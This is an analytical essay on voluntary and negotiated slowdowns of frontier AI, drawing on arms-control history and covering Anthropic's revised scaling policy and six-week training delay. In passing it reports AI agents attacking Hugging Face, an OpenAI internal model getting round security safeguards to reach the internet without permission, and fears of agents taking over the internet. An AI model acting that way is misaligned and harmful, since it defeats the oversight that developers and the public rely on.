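The test moratorium is the closest match for a pause in frontier AI, because both sides would give up something valuable and could secretly prepare to resume. A developer could keep its chips and researchers ready, much as the Soviet Union prepared its test series, and start again within days. But an atmospheric test showed the whole world that the pause was over, whereas a company could train a model and use it internally without telling anyone. The United States also kept its arsenal throughout the moratorium. If advanced AI gave its owner a decisive advantage, a country that had paused might have nothing comparable to fall back on.

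As in biological research, the same people and equipment can do both peaceful and dangerous work in AI. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws lessons for AI from agreements in such fields. Large data centres are easier to find than germ laboratories, but algorithmic research may be as hard to find as the laboratories. A state that cheats can also harm itself, as the Soviet Union did with the Sverdlovsk leak. The leak did not stop the Soviet programme, so a similar accident with AI might not stop a government that badly wanted to win.

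In 1991, the American and Soviet governments both worried that dangerous weapons would end up in the wrong hands. Today's governments could share a similar fear that an AI will escape everyone's control. However, the warheads given up in 1991 were old weapons that both sides understood and no longer needed, while an AI developer would be giving up a system that does not exist yet and might prove very valuable.

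Like satellite debris, an uncontrolled AI could harm every country, including the one that made it. But the anti-satellite pledge draws a clear line, since a missile either destroys something in orbit or it doesn't. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* lists clear lines among the conditions that help arms control succeed. A limit on AI training runs would need an arbitrary threshold, and companies could respond by improving their models in ways it didn't cover, just as the military rivalry in space moved to weapons in orbit.

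By Kydd's logic, how sure a state must be that its rival will match its restraint depends on the stakes. If a matched step is worth 6 and an exploited one means a loss of 1, which may be roughly the position with anti-satellite tests, a well-meaning state should act if it sees more than a 14% chance of a match. If exploitation would mean a loss of 50, because the rival might gain lasting dominance, the state needs to be more than 89% sure. A delay of a few weeks in AI development risks much less than a long halt, so the historical cases are a better guide to short delays.

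A long pause in AI would also become easier to break as it went on. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that computing power keeps growing while development stands still, so a cheat can do the same work faster. If computing power doubled every year and were the only limit on progress, work that would have taken a cheat 32 months at the start of a five-year pause would take one month at the end. In 1961, the United States could tolerate the delay when it needed two weeks to resume testing underground and almost eight months to resume in the air.

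## What have AI companies achieved by slowing down on their own?

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but published only a version less than a tenth that size. It feared people would use the full model for spam and disinformation. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. By then, two graduate students at Brown University had published a copy that took about $50,000 of computing, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. OpenAI looked for misuse during those nine months and found no strong evidence of any. The delay affected only who could use GPT-2, and OpenAI went on to build a much larger successor.

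Anthropic kept its first Claude model from the public in 2022 because it did not want to set off a race. Dario Amodei puts the delay at roughly six months, so Claude, which came out in March 2023, might otherwise have appeared in September 2022. OpenAI started the race anyway by releasing ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Assuming Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT, the delay put off the race by about two and a half months. The rest of the delay made little difference to anyone but Anthropic, which had given up its chance to be first.

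### The promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of capability and the safeguards each required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of stronger models if safeguards fall behind.

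Anthropic's promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, that the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the promise was firm. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast".

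Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026, before its models had reached the levels at which the promise would have been hardest to keep. Anthropic (2026) said that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time the trials ended. Anthropic also said that the US government had shifted its focus from safety to competitiveness, and that no single company could meet the strictest security standard.

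The main argument, made in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

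In the payoff table's terms, Anthropic was claiming that holding back alone (S) is worse than racing together (P), even for safety. Whether that is true depends on how soon a paused company runs out of useful research. In September 2026, Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI can go wrong. If so, a company that stopped training new models could still have plenty to study for some time, though it might eventually lose the revenue and staff it needs for the research.

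The revised policy contains three promises that depend on competitors. The promises mostly concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers. For AI research, this roughly means doubling the pace of progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
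| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match their safety, and to delay until it can |
| One competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To try hard to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The policy therefore calls for delay when Anthropic is well ahead or when everyone else is careful, but not in a close race with a careless rival, which is the most dangerous situation in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing, which is a much weaker promise.

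Williams and Freund point out that the revision also changed which safeguards Anthropic starts with. It used to start with strict ones and could relax them if rivals did not have similar ones. It now starts with looser ones and tightens them if rivals tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic does not know what its rivals are doing, which it admits will often be the case. The new policy does not call for a pause in that situation, as the old one would have.

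How much the world lost by this depends on whether Anthropic would ever have kept the promise. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely. They also argue that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could force the company to stop. On balance they prefer honesty about what the company will do, although they regret losing a pause that would have been a credible warning to others. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some outsiders concluded that safety commitments from AI companies are worth nothing.

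OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and both made exceptions for competition. OpenAI's 2025 version allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first say so publicly and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind says in its framework that its adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether others adopt them. One careless developer could therefore give several companies a reason to weaken their safeguards at the same time.

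The pledges led to some safety measures, though not to a pause. Anthropic says its policy led it to build filters against requests for help with biological weapons, and it began using those filters in May 2025. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but they don't limit how fast a company may develop AI.

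### From a call to slow down to a delay

In June 2026, Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself* argued that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint one. The company endorsed the employees' statement the next month. Amodei's September essay went further, saying that the industry had to slow down. Amodei wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed what could go wrong. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally badly behaved but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

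Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could "greatly reduce the risk", if researchers spent it on safety. But the only step Anthropic took alone in September was to give outside evaluators much the same access as its employees. Limits on speed would have to wait for other companies and governments.

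Anthropic's October prospectus suggested that the company would slow down only together with the rest of the industry, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic's business plan centered on AI that improves itself, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without such AI.

On 5 November, an outside analysis found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. According to the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. Meeting the threshold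 did not by itself oblige Anthropic to delay anything, because the policy also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic planned to use the time to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it does what its developers intend. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

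As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it to improve future models. This wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) takes the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists further steps by Anthropic. The company stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, which delayed some launches. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from building more capable models to safety work, and more than 100 others, including several of the most senior, were following. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal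 systems.

Even a complete halt of six weeks would not have undone the year's acceleration. A company that doubles its speed but stops for six weeks of the year still makes about 77% more progress than it did the year before (2 × 46/52 = 1.77). Anthropic delayed only one training run and continued the rest of its research.

### Six weeks or three days?

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", thinking of the company's place in a close race, where a new model that arrives six weeks late can lose customers. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, instead estimated how much the delay postponed dangerous capabilities, and his median was two to three days.

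Its estimate comes from a computer model in which AI gradually takes over AI research, speeding up its own development. The forecasters add a policy to the simulation and see how much later AI reaches certain milestones. Many of the inputs have never been measured, so the model produces a wide range of possible delays. Half of them are shorter than the median and half are longer.

A much simpler calculation shows why a six-week delay could matter so little. Suppose the new model would have made Anthropic's research 7% faster than its existing models do. By going without it for 42 days, Anthropic would lose 42 × (1 − 1/1.07), or about 2.7 days of progress. If the speedup were 30%, the loss would be about 10 days.

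The low figure therefore depends on the next model being only a small step towards the danger. If that model were itself the first dangerous one, delaying it by six weeks would delay the danger by up to six weeks, unless a rival built a dangerous model sooner. Lifland also thinks the estimate is slightly too low. It covers only the pretraining delay, and moving senior researchers to safety work could slow Anthropic further. Because it measures only time, it also leaves out anything Anthropic does to make the model safer or harder to steal.

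The project's forecasters think other measures would gain more time. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's model to study waiting periods in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of a 15% cap on the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

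| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait before using new models for research | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research and 4 weeks to the automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
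| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to fully automated AI research and 3.5–5 months to the automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year (Larsen and Dean) |

A waiting period delays superintelligence by more than its own length because it applies again to each new model. The effect is still modest, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Each day of waiting delays superintelligence by 2.6 days when the wait is 14 days long, but by only 2.1 days when it is 60. At the 60-day rate, it would take a wait of about 174 days to gain the year that Amodei hoped for. The real figure is probably higher, since the gain per day falls as the wait gets longer.

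Lifland's figures for waiting periods are also generous. Lifland assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's wait covers only models that advance the frontier, and the company can end the experiment whenever it likes. A rival a few months behind could also reach the milestone first if it did not wait.

### What the other companies did

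Altman, Hassabis and Musk voiced support for pacing after Amodei's September essay, but this required no sacrifice, so competitors could learn little from it about what the three men's companies would do.

OpenAI did delay training its most powerful models that month, but only after an accident. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's internal models had got round security safeguards and accessed the internet without permission. The delay is therefore poor evidence that one company's restraint leads another to hold back. Anthropic's delay came later and, according to Amodei, no incident caused it. But he had written in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, so OpenAI's accidents may have slowed Anthropic more than Anthropic's example slowed OpenAI.

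Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, along with shared safety standards. The limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that month basing such limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Companies would promise not to go past a given level until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI.

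Pachocki also published a graph of OpenAI's progress on this measure, which companies rarely reveal. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's graph in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describing this as "responding in kind". Kaplan thinks the measure is a useful research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

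Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could cheat on such a limit. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would score worse because it would predict ordinary text worse, but it could still be extremely capable. The three writers would still welcome the limit, though they think others would work better.

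The exchange of graphs is the clearest case in 2026 of one company matching another's voluntary step. It resembles the small first moves that Osgood recommended, and it gives each company a little more information about the other. It was also a far smaller sacrifice for both than delaying training would have been.

Google DeepMind kept up its pace, releasing four new models in the seven weeks to 18 November, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited Gemini's recent leap to AI that helps improve itself. OpenAI announced two new models that November in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. All these models were ready before Anthropic made its delay public, so we can't tell from their release whether rivals tried to take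 advantage of the delay. The first models that could show a response will come out in 2027.

### A smaller pause than some wanted

Anthropic delayed part of its work without asking anything of its rivals. Weeks earlier, *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) had argued for a larger, conditional pause. A leading company would stop all its frontier training, and perhaps its smaller capabilities research too, and move the staff to alignment and products. If this did not lead others to pause, the company would resume the work it had stopped.

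This kind of pause limits the company's potential losses, and the company can define it to suit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. Irving admits that the condition creates a problem, because the company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause is influencing anyone, and companies seldom act on such evidence. Anthropic avoided this by tying its delay to its own progress on safety, but rivals had nothing to gain by joining in, since Anthropic would resume on the same terms whatever they did.

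### Was the delay sincere, and does it matter?

By Kydd's logic, a delay shows good intentions only if a company that meant to race would not make it. The AI Futures Project estimates a loss of three days of progress, which a racing company could easily accept, so the delay is weaker evidence. The postponed launches and the transfer of senior researchers were probably bigger sacrifices and are therefore better evidence.

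Outsiders could not easily check the delay either. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. The evaluators inside Anthropic could also say whether this was the case, so their presence may do more for trust than the delay itself.

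Amodei hopes to influence rivals mainly by example, and calls this a "race to the top". Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says other companies then become "much more interested" in the practice. This could help spread safety tests or the use of outside evaluators, which a rival can copy without falling behind. But when a company delays, disappointed customers can go to a rival, which rewards the rival for carrying on.

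Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company has to stay near the front to lead this race, and so pulls the others towards superintelligence as well as better safety. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but argues that the example works better when it comes from the leader.

The delay may also help bring about a law. The second essay proposes that Congress require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how quickly companies can use new models to build the next ones, and pace frontier development. A company that already follows a rule can hardly call it unworkable. Lifland values the 14-day wait partly as practice for a longer one. Of the proposed measures, evaluators have spread furthest so far. Anthropic committed to them in September, a White House accord then recommended similar steps, and six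 companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors.

A law would also serve Anthropic's interests, since Anthropic would lose less ground if its rivals slowed down too. Better security protects its most valuable property. Investors did not seem alarmed by the announcement. Anthropic's shares, which had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, were up about 8% early that day, though one morning's trading proves little. None of this means the delay was insincere. If a step benefits a company overall, the company can take it without waiting for its rivals, but taking it is weak evidence that the company would make a larger sacrifice.

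### When restraint looks like collusion

On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). If competitors agree to hold back a product, customers may pay more or get a worse one.

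The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and companies that slow down separately have not made one. But a company that stops can lead another to stop only if the other company sees it. If companies announce their delays, praise each other's and explain what would make them continue, others are more likely to follow, but plaintiffs also have more evidence. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to slow down quietly, which would not encourage its rivals to do the same.

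Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that AI companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, which could clarify what companies can legally discuss. If a law set the same limit for every company, they would not need to agree on one among themselves.

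### Who should set the pace?

Under its current policy, Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress towards them and decides what the public may read. Williams and Freund call this grading its own homework. They also argue that if no developer can safely hold back while others race, as Anthropic reasons, the company should go beyond voluntary steps and push harder for regulation.

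Lifland supports giving the government the power to block the training, internal use or release of dangerous models, despite expecting "many huge problems" with it. The alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits. Amodei also wants the government to have this power, but he believes that AI can be safe if companies make the right choices. He says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this, but until there is a law, the company makes that judgement itself.

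One commenter's defence of Anthropic shows why this is a problem. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if it wins the race, and a 60% chance if a rival does. With even odds of winning, it puts the chance of a good outcome at 70% if it races and 60% if it stops, so it races. But its rival may believe the same about itself. Both companies then keep racing because each thinks it is the safer one, and at least one of them is wrong.
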